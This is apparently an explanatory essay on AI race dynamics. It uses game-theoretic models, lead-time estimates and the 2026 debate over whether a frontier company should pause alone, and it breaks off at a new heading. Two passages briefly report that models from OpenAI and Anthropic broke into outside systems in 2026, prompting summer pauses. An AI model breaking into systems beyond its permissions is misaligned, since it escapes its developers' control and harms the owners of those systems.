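The researchers then let developers pledge to work safely. A pledge counted only if both developers made it. A developer that broke its pledge was slowed down as punishment, but one that openly refused to pledge was not punished. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, work safely if the other developer also pledged, work unsafely if it did not, and punish cheats. Pledging reduced unsafe work there without discouraging it in the low-risk range, where unsafe work did more good than harm. However, punishing a cheat had to slow the punisher only a little. When it slowed both equally, some developers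 that pledged and then cheated survived.

In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. That assumption fits a failed product much better than it fits a loss of control over AI, which would hurt careful developers along with everyone else.

### What winning is worth

Some developers may not be in any of the three games, because they don't prefer a joint halt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how this can happen. In its version of the race, two players who are always safe average 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe average 68 before accounting for disaster. Joint safety is better only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13 percent. A company that put the risk at 5 percent would turn down a joint halt in that game, however much it trusted its rival.

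People who see a prisoner's dilemma in the AI race usually think that winning is worth a great deal and that losing is terrible. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

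Two teams at full enmity each cut their safety to one half when neither knows its own or its rival's skill and skill counts for as much as cutting corners. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither had cut safety, but half of all races end in disaster. That share rises to 80 percent with five teams and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity.

More information raised the risk of disaster, which surprised the authors. When skill counts for twice as much, two teams at full enmity have no disasters if they know nothing about anyone's skill. By the paper's formulas, the risk is 33 percent if each team knows its own skill and 42 percent if each knows both, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. This result concerns knowing how strong a rival is. The model can't show the effect of knowing whether a rival has stopped, because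 no team in it can stop.

At full enmity, a team also considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Much of the pressure to race follows from those two assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, likewise assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop the technology. Each country can choose only between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The study concludes that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

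### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. The winner of a race loses control of its system 15 percent of the time, and this catastrophe can be worse than losing the race, even to a winner that takes everything. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 3 means that the disaster is three times as bad as the victory is good.

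For two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- If the cost is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this range.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, so they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

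If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds also change when one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced, and the cost of a disaster is 2. The leader then pauses whatever the follower does, because it is far enough ahead to do so. The follower races regardless, since racing is its only chance to catch up. If the cost is above roughly 3.6, the follower pauses too. Evenly matched rivals need either mutual trust or a much greater fear of disaster before both will pause.

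The 15 percent is a rough figure that the authors drew from surveys about various bad outcomes. In the model, one of the two states still eventually wins if both pause, so the model describes a delay for safety better than an indefinite halt. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Economists without that connection have reached a similar conclusion about companies. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research carries a growing risk of permanently ending both firms' profits. While the risk is low, each firm prefers to keep developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Two companies can therefore start in a contest where trusting the other to stop would not persuade either to stop, and later enter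 an assurance game because their models have become more dangerous. The change comes roughly when the risk of ruin from further research equals the proportional gain in profit from it. If three more months of work would raise profits by 10 percent, a firm would accept a 4 percent risk of ruin but not a 12 percent one.

Stopping is permanent in that model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, lets firms pace development by pausing and restarting while safety research catches up. Lasting joint pacing is unstable when risk is low, a permanent race is unstable when risk is high, and both are stable in between. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down alone until its rival draws level, then resumes racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares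 only about profit would still refuse to slow down alone.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms give up less growth while they wait for it. The firms count only their own lost profits when they consider a disaster. If they gave any weight to the harm to others, they would slow down sooner.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds the view at the far end, that whoever builds a sufficiently advanced AI with anything like present methods will kill everyone. On this view, a joint halt is worth 4 and every other outcome is worth 0. Alder loses nothing by halting alone, because it would have died anyway, but it gains nothing unless Birch halts too. Counting the profits Alder could make before everyone dies hardly changes this. If those profits make racing worth 0.1 whatever Birch does, Alder should still halt as long as it sees more than a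 2.5 percent chance that Birch will. But Birch may not share this view. If Birch expects to survive and win, it will keep going, and Alder's halt is worthwhile only if it changes Birch's mind or helps to bring in somebody who can stop Birch.

### Doubts about the rival

Alder has to guess which game Birch thinks it is playing, and a wrong guess can keep both companies racing. Suppose both have the payoffs of the assurance game, but Alder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Birch is a company that never stops. Even if Alder is certain that Birch would otherwise halt, it can be at most 60 percent sure that Birch will halt, and it needs to be two-thirds sure before it halts too. So Alder races. If Birch has the same suspicion about Alder, both race even though both would prefer a joint halt.

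Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when firms may be facing a rival that never stops. With little trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. With a lot of trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Several writers think that the United States and China are in this position. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call superintelligence a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it would greatly increase the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. But that assumption also raises the value of winning, so their argument works only if the dangers grow faster than that value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against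 racing to AGI*, add that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. If they are right, p in the calculations above depends partly on what Alder does, and a company that races because it expects its rival to race may make the rival more likely to do so.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In an assurance game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, but each can choose only its own restraint, which would leave it with a payoff of 0 if the other continued. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, more carefully says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

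Asking a rival what it would do is of limited help. Hassabis's answer at Davos, that he thought he would advocate a pause if everyone else paused, points to the assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. But in all three games, a company that plans to race does better if its rival halts. It gets 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game and 5 instead of 0 in chicken. If saying it would halt makes its rival more likely to halt, a company has a reason to say so whether or not it plans to.

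## Does stopping alone hand the frontier to someone else?

A company that halts alone cannot stop its rivals from continuing, and one of them may build the next, more dangerous generation of AI instead. If the company that halts is the most careful one, its decision could make everyone less safe. Anthropic raised this objection in its June essay, warning that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors catch up".

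A lone halt could also lead developers to take more risks. The researchers who worry least about the danger can leave for a developer that is still training, and investors and customers can follow them. When the halted company resumes, it faces closer competition than before and has less time for safety, just as models become more dangerous.

The strength of the objection depends mainly on how long the halt lasts compared with the company's lead and how much more dangerous the next developer would be.

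### How much delay a lone halt buys

Suppose Alder leads and Birch is L months behind. Alder is on course to reach some dangerous capability in month T, so Birch will reach it in month T + L. If Alder halts for d months and Birch carries on exactly as before, Alder arrives in month T + d instead. The capability first exists when the earlier of the two gets there, so the halt delays it by

min(d, L),

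the smaller of the halt and the lead.

Suppose Alder is due to arrive in month 12 and Birch in month 18, which gives Alder a six-month lead. If Alder halts for three months, it still arrives first, in month 15, and the world gains three months. If it halts for nine, it arrives in month 21, three months after Birch. The world gains only six months, because the last three months of the halt put Alder second without delaying the first arrival.

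A company that is already behind does not delay a capability by halting alone. If Birch stops, Alder still reaches it in month 12. Two companies that halt together can cause a longer delay than either could alone. If Cedar is ten months behind Alder, and Alder and Birch both stop for a year, the capability arrives ten months late, when Cedar reaches it.

### When the delay is worth having

Suppose each month of delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, because researchers and governments use the time well. Suppose also that the risk is higher if Birch gets there first. The table shows how Alder's halt changes the total risk when its lead is six months.

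| Extra risk if Birch is first | Alder halts for 3 months | Alder halts for 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Falls by 3 points | Falls by 4 points |
| 6 points | Falls by 3 points | No change |
| 10 points | Falls by 3 points | Rises by 4 points |

The nine-month halt helps only if Birch adds less than six points of risk, because the halt gains six months of delay, each worth one point. If each month were worth two points, the break-even would be 12 points.

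The three-month halt helps in every row because Alder stays in front, but it uses up half of Alder's lead. One argument against slowing down, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that safety work is probably most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system. If a month of delay gains half a point now and two points next year, a three-month halt now gains 1.5 points but could lose six later, unless Alder rebuilds its lead in the meantime.

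There is also a case for slowing down early. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that people who wait for the right moment may never act, because they may not agree that it has come until more dangerous milestones have passed. Slowing down early would also give governments practice.

The extra risk from Birch could come from how a government uses the AI rather than from accidents. Someone who fears what an authoritarian government would do with superhuman AI will consider a Chinese victory a great harm even if Chinese engineers are just as careful as American ones. Two people could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the United States should halt.

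There is little evidence about how careful the followers are. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking, whereas the public versions of the American models had safeguards switched on. This suggests that the American models are better protected against misuse, though not necessarily against loss of control. It is harder to say which of the American leaders is more careful, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026.

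### How long are the leads?

Most published estimates of a lead measure how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. A company considering a halt needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and shows that the two figures can be far apart.

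Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method, which comes from school exams, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so success on a hard test counts for more. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so points can be roughly converted into months.

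In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156. That spread equals less than three months of progress, and the margin of error on each score is more than ten points wide, so even the order is uncertain. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners. scaling01 estimates its score at about 161, which would put Anthropic about six weeks ahead.

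Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was eight points, which open models would need about seven months to gain at the frontier's usual pace. The time they would need to reach closed models' current scores was therefore probably longer than four months. The UK's AI Security Institute got similar results on hacking tasks, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. It found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

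Estimates of the American lead over China vary more:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. It chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looked only about two months behind.
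- scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July on Epoch's index. On an index weighted towards everyday usefulness, the gap was only about a month and a half. Looking forward, the blogger's central estimates had Chinese models matching Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its release.

Some reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. These figures don't translate into months. Two models that both score near the top of an easy test will look close even if one is far better at hard problems. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. The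 gap may also widen again. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

In the simple model, if one American company halts alone, another American company passes it in perhaps one to three months. If the United States halted all its companies at once, it could take roughly four to 11 months for a foreign developer to pass them.

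### What small steps would buy

Few companies are considering a nine-month halt, but the same reasoning applies to shorter delays. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project ran several of the steps discussed in November through their model of AI progress. The model's milestones include an AI that fully automates AI research and, later, one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | Median delay to automated AI research | Median delay to automated white-collar work |
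|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer wait. The modelling generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low.

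About 95 percent of the six-week delay disappears, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and the next run can presumably start with better algorithms. Waiting between models slows development more, because each model helps to build the next and the delays add up.

These are medians of very wide ranges. Between April and December 2025, improvements to the model moved the group's median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence did, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The difference between two runs of the same model, one with a delay and one without, may be more reliable than the date in either. But a company that waits alone delays the frontier by the full length of its wait only if its lead is at least that long.

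### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that Birch carries on as before. But Birch might slow down, because followers learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff and sometimes training their own models on its models' outputs (distillation). Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories knows how much it helps them.

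The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress depends on American models and algorithms. This implies that the follower would move at roughly half speed during a halt. If Birch does so during Alder's nine-month halt, it closes only four and a half months of the six-month gap. Alder is still first, in month 21, and the world gains nine months instead of the six it would gain if Birch kept its full speed.

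This effect is limited because a halt usually leaves existing products on sale, so followers can keep distilling the leader's current model until they match it. scaling01 also points out that catching up is easier than leading, since followers can see from the frontier which direction to take. Even a slower follower still gains on a leader that has stopped.

The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to prevent a determined state from stealing their AI, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have it almost as soon as they do. A company that stopped advancing and put its effort into security might end up with a longer lead over China in the most important capabilities.

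Birch might also speed up. Alder's researchers may leave for a company where they can still train new models, and Alder may rent out chips it no longer needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much the chips could help. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in its model the growth rate of that length is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Suppose Birch's computing power normally triples every year. If Birch doubled it overnight by renting Alder's chips, it would reach a level of computing power that would otherwise take about seven and a half months. The gain in capability would come later, because new algorithms take time to find.

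If new staff and chips made Birch one and a half times as fast during the nine-month halt, it would reach the dangerous capability in month 13.5, so the halt would delay that capability by only a month and a half. At twice the speed, Birch would reach it in month 9, three months before Alder would have without a halt.

Whether followers speed up or slow down probably depends on who halts. If the whole United States stopped, its researchers and chips could not easily move to Chinese companies, which would also have no new American models to copy. But staff at a single San Francisco company that stopped could be working for a nearby rival within weeks. Alder could reduce that risk by using its chips to serve customers and do safety research, and by paying its best people to stay.

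Money is another omission. A company that stops improving its models will lose customers as rivals release better ones, and safety research is expensive. At first, though, a halt frees up resources. Suppose Alder spends $10 billion a year on developing more capable models and $1 billion on safety. If it halts and moves a fifth of the development budget to safety, its safety spending triples. A short halt could therefore pay for much more safety work, while a long one might leave Alder unable to afford its current safety work.

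Progress speeds up when a halt ends, because during the halt chips keep improving, staff keep having ideas, and the company can prepare data for its next training run. If Alder makes up a third of the lost time after a nine-month halt, it arrives in month 18, level with Birch. That helps Alder but reduces the benefit everyone hoped to get from the halt. Faster progress also leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. The AI Futures Project worries about this mostly for long international agreements, because idle chips could pile up for years and allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. A lone company's halt would probably be too short for so many chips to pile up.

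### "Others will do it anyway"

A company can also defend continuing by citing its marginal risk, which is how much its participation in the race changes the total danger. If rivals will build the same system a few weeks later, the company may conclude that it adds almost no risk. Anthropic's 2024 exception for reckless rivals rested on this reasoning.

The argument that stopping alone hands the frontier to someone else can be correct for one company, taking the others' behaviour as given. But it fails when every company uses it. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent if any of three companies continues and 5 percent if all three stop. While the other two continue, each can truthfully say that its own halt would not change the risk, yet together they add 15 percentage points.

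The argument is stronger still if a company believes it is safer than its rivals, because its presence at the frontier then seems to reduce the danger. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each laboratory may believe this about itself and conclude that it should keep going, but they cannot all be right. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each put their own risk at 10 percent and their rivals' at 15, at least two of them have misjudged somebody. A company that wants to rely on being the most careful should therefore get the opinion of outsiders who have examined both it and its rivals.

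A company that stops can reduce the total risk even if another company takes the lead. If the danger comes from a capability existing at all, the first developer to reach it matters most, but some of the danger comes from each developer separately, since any of them could lose control of its own system. As an example of a limit that regulators might set, the AI Futures Project uses an average risk of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. If those risks are independent, the total is about 3 percent a month, and it falls to about 2 percent if one company stops, even if that company also loses its lead. The reduction would be smaller if the company that stopped was the safest of the three, or if the other two took over its staff and chips and ran greater risks as a result.

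This reasoning does not give a company grounds to refuse a joint halt. If the others offer to stop too and can show that they have, a company that continues will be creating a risk that would not otherwise exist.

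## Can stopping first bring others to stop?

A company that halts alone may delay AI development by only a few months, but people who favour stopping first usually also hope that rivals and governments will follow. In the autumn of 2026, people who nearly all want AI development to be safer argued publicly and at length about this hope. The argument began with *Against SURA*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years.

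SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously have a moral duty to stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Alexander objects that people who say this have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

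Scott Alexander wants a halt. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing to negotiate a mutual pause with China, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says he would most prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves.

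### The fallback that a lone stop would use up

Alexander calls working for a global pause Plan A and puts everything else under Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and opposes Plan C, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his account, the careful companies race now and widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

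Suppose Alder and Birch are careful, Cedar is not, and Cedar is six months behind both. Under Plan C, Alder and Birch would reach the dangerous point, stop together and have up to six months for safety research. If they stopped for six months today while Cedar carried on, they would reach the dangerous point at the same time as Cedar and have no time left to stop there for safety research.

Alexander thinks that Plan A is better but will probably fail, and that much of the world's chance of a good outcome therefore comes from Plan C. Mowshowitz agrees and considers this Alexander's strongest point. Plan A benefits from public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology, while Plan C benefits from companies whose staff care about alignment. If everyone who cares about alignment resigns, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C.

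Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander on economic grounds. A company can reduce risk by monitoring its training more closely or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but both cost money and time. It can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the followers would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. (Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored the post. Decker says the views in it are independent.)

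Decker also thinks it is too early to stop, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. But a lead is hard to save for that long when the leaders are only a few months apart, because one good training run by a rival can erase it. Decker's argument is stronger against a pause that waits for proof of safety. He expects that nobody will ever be certain that alignment is solved, so such a pause would never end.

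### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He argues that Alexander's post attacks a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this deep into the post. Irving's version begins with one frontier company announcing that it has stopped capability research. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or its small-scale capability research as well. It would move the affected staff to alignment and product work rather than dismiss them. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

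The company would also decide for itself what the pause covers. Alder could stop its pretraining team, let its product team keep working and announce the pause the same day. A joint agreement would need one definition that fits Alder, Birch and Cedar, which may divide the same work among their teams quite differently. Under Irving's proposal, Alder would invite other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen its definition over time, so that it became compatible with what they were doing.

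This plan answers much of Alexander's objection because it covers what happens if the race continues. Alder would lose some of its lead but keep its staff and income. It could limit the loss in advance, but it would have to state how long it would wait and what would count as following. For example, it would need a rule for whether to resume if Birch stopped and Cedar did not, or if Birch slowed down by a third.

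Restarting might also be harder than Irving's plan suggests. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends heavily on investment momentum and that investors are easily scared, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. This is mainly an argument against stopping the whole industry. If Alder stopped alone, investors could move their money to Birch. AI progress would then continue, but Alder might be unable to pay for its next training run.

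Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a general stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it would to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Her point is about society, which would still want the benefits of AI after a pause. It is less reassuring for a single company, whose customers can get those benefits elsewhere.

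### Is a conditional promise easier?

Irving denies that a conditional promise to stop is "strictly easier" than a lone pause. It looks easier to obtain because a company that would stop whatever its rivals did would presumably also stop if they stopped, and many companies that refuse to stop alone might accept the condition. But to keep the promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted with the help of game theory, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

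Suppose Alder has promised to halt if Birch and Cedar do. Birch announces that it has stopped training, but a former employee says it is still testing new algorithms. Birch's data centres are as busy as before, though they may only be serving customers. Cedar says it will stop as soon as it sees Alder stop. Alder's executives must now decide whether their condition has been met, whether Birch is bluffing, and what Cedar will conclude if they wait another month. Anyone at Alder who would prefer to continue can delay the halt by asking for more evidence.

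Pausing alone is expensive, but Alder can decide to do it without interpreting a rival's behaviour. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 fit Irving's view, since each company was responding to its own models and not to its rival. But no leading developer has yet announced a long halt and given its rivals the chance to respond.

Irving's own plan still has part of this problem, because before resuming, Alder must judge whether anyone has followed. But Alder will already have stopped by then, so unclear evidence prolongs a pause, whereas under the conditional promise it prevents one from starting. Better verification would make it easier both to keep the conditional promise and to decide when to end a lone pause.

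### Would stopping ruin the fallback?

Mowshowitz accepts that the world as a whole should both work for a global pause and prepare in case it fails. But one person or group can specialise, and he thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. If every careful person left every frontier company, Plan C would suffer. He is unsure about smaller steps but expects reasonable ones to help Plan C too, on balance. For example, an engineer who leaves Alder with a public warning could make Alder's board more cautious and politicians more willing to negotiate.

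Plan C also requires the careful companies to stop when they are most tempted to continue. Carlsmith says safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A six-month lead is no use to a company that lacks capability restraint. Alexander accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on a pause when the time comes. If that risk is 50 percent, a six-month lead provides only three months of extra safety research on average, so a company that stops alone today gives up less than it seems to. A short pause now would also let a company practise stopping and show outsiders whether it can.

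### How a first stop might spread

A stop can change a rival's beliefs because it is expensive. As calculated earlier for the assurance game, Birch should halt only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Alder will. Suppose Birch starts out 50 percent sure that Alder is willing to join a lasting halt. A willing Alder would make a costly short pause first 60 percent of the time, and an unwilling one would do so 15 percent of the time. If Birch sees the pause, its confidence should rise to

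(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80 percent,

which is enough for it to halt. But if an unwilling Alder would announce the same pause 40 percent of the time, perhaps because its next training run was late anyway, Birch's confidence rises only to 60 percent and it keeps going. None of this would move Birch in a prisoner's dilemma.

There is a little evidence that companies match each other's commitments. After Anthropic committed in September to admitting outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That step slowed neither company's research, so it shows only that a rival may match a commitment that requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's pause in the summer could not have influenced rivals at the time, because outsiders learned of it only afterwards. The November delay was public from the start, but no rival publicly matched it in its first week. In the essay that StanislavKrym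 quotes, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close.

Public alarm could lead rivals to stop even if they are not persuaded themselves. A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its next product is too dangerous is harder to dismiss than a campaigner. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a 2026 article labelled as fiction, describes such a pause and compares it to a hypothetical decision by Apple to halt iPhone production because studies had linked smartphones to teenage suicide. A pause like this would get attention because companies almost never do such things. But a vague warning would probably not be enough. The company would have to publish what it had found, explain which remedies it had tried, and show why its rivals were likely to face the same danger.

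The evidence is mixed on whether stopping would alarm others. Mowshowitz says that people who quit major laboratories while raising the alarm are "obviously" effective, but Karnofsky expected nobody to become concerned if a company announced that it was continuing despite unsafe conditions. A company that stopped would be bigger news, but no case from the frontier shows how much bigger. The summer's pauses came shortly before the leading chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, but the break-ins that caused those pauses may have alarmed people more than the pauses did.

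Some people who want a halt are wary of public alarm. Grace says they seem to imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation. Someone who fears a badly designed ban more than she does would give public involvement less weight as a route to a halt.

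Stopping first also changes what a company wants from government. Once Alder has stopped, it loses money every month that Birch continues, so it has a strong commercial reason to lobby for a law that stops Birch too. Alder can also answer Sacks's challenge to slow down before any law requires it. So far, the results are small. Anthropic paired its 14-day wait with a request that Congress require a longer one, but by early December no government had ordered a halt.

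Publishing a definition that others can copy has the best record of influencing them, at least for measures short of a halt. After Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, rival companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers then drew on these policies. But the laws left out the most demanding part, the commitment to pause, and Anthropic later weakened its own commitment.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, offers a more complete design. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers receive a notice and pause related work too. They all resume only after the danger has been analysed, precautions are in place and certain safety thresholds have been met. In the first version the paper describes, participation is voluntary and depends on public pressure. The companies stopped separately in the summer of 2026,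 which suggests that no such notice system was in operation.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

For a country, the same idea leads to the AI Futures Project's recommendation to pause, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Lifland bases this on how long he expects safety work to take. He and his colleagues estimate that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Lifland's estimate is right, the lead will run out too early even if the United States uses it perfectly, so resuming slowly can't replace an international agreement.

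Pausing before the talks is meant to show China that the United States is serious. A leading country that proposes a freeze while continuing its own development may appear to want to lock in its advantage. If it stops first, its advantage shrinks during the talks. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and pauses for four. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls to four months. If they slow to half speed because they have no new American models to learn from, the lead falls to six months.

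China would gain from prolonging the talks. Lifland would have the United States resume development if the Chinese leadership seems determined to race "come what may", while trying to slow China by other means. This would discourage delay only if China believed that the United States would resume. A date for resuming is hard to set in advance, because a government that is stalling looks much like one that is negotiating slowly. Amodei would instead have the American industry stop only as part of a global pause that China had joined.

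### How much must a lone pause achieve?

A lone pause is worthwhile, even if it probably fails, when it raises the chance of a joint halt by enough. Suppose that:

- A joint halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points.
- The chance of a joint halt is 5 percent if Alder carries on.
- Each month of delay now lowers the risk by half a point, but each month of lead that Alder loses will raise it by two points later.

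If Alder pauses for three months and nobody follows, the pause lowers risk by 1.5 points but raises it by six, a net increase of 4.5 points. If the others do follow, the lost lead no longer matters, and the joint halt lowers risk by 20 points. If Alder carries on, the chance of a joint halt is 5 percent, so risk falls by an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. If Alder pauses and the chance of a joint halt is q, risk falls by an average of 20q − 4.5(1 − q) points. This is greater than 1 when q is above about 22 percent, so the pause must raise the chance of a joint halt by about 17 percentage points to lower risk more than carrying on would.

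More generally, if B is the benefit of a joint halt, C is the cost of a pause that nobody follows, and q₀ is the chance of a joint halt without the pause, the required increase is

(1 − q₀) × C / (B + C).

| Benefit of a joint halt | Increase needed for a one-month pause | Increase needed for a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 points | 29 points |
| 20 points | 7 points | 17 points |
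| 40 points | 3 points | 10 points |

As the table shows, Irving's limit matters because a company that gives up after one month needs much less success to justify the attempt. But the limit also gives rivals less time to respond.

Anthropic's six-week delay could shorten its lead by even less. If the loss is only two and a half days, in line with Lifland's estimate, and the other figures stay the same, the delay would need to raise the chance of a joint halt by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. But a rival that accepts Lifland's estimate will also see that Anthropic gave up very little, and will learn less from the signal.

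Much of the dispute is about which values to put into this formula. Someone who thinks that any company's superintelligence would kill everyone sees no fallback to protect, so C is zero and any increase in the chance of a joint halt is enough to justify pausing. Alexander thinks that C is large. He also thinks that SURA would make a global pause less likely, in which case no benefit from a joint halt could outweigh C. If a pause slows the followers enough, C may be negative, and pausing is worthwhile whether or not anyone joins. Nobody has measured how much a lone pause would change the chance of a joint halt, so all of these positions rest on judgement.

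### The moral claim

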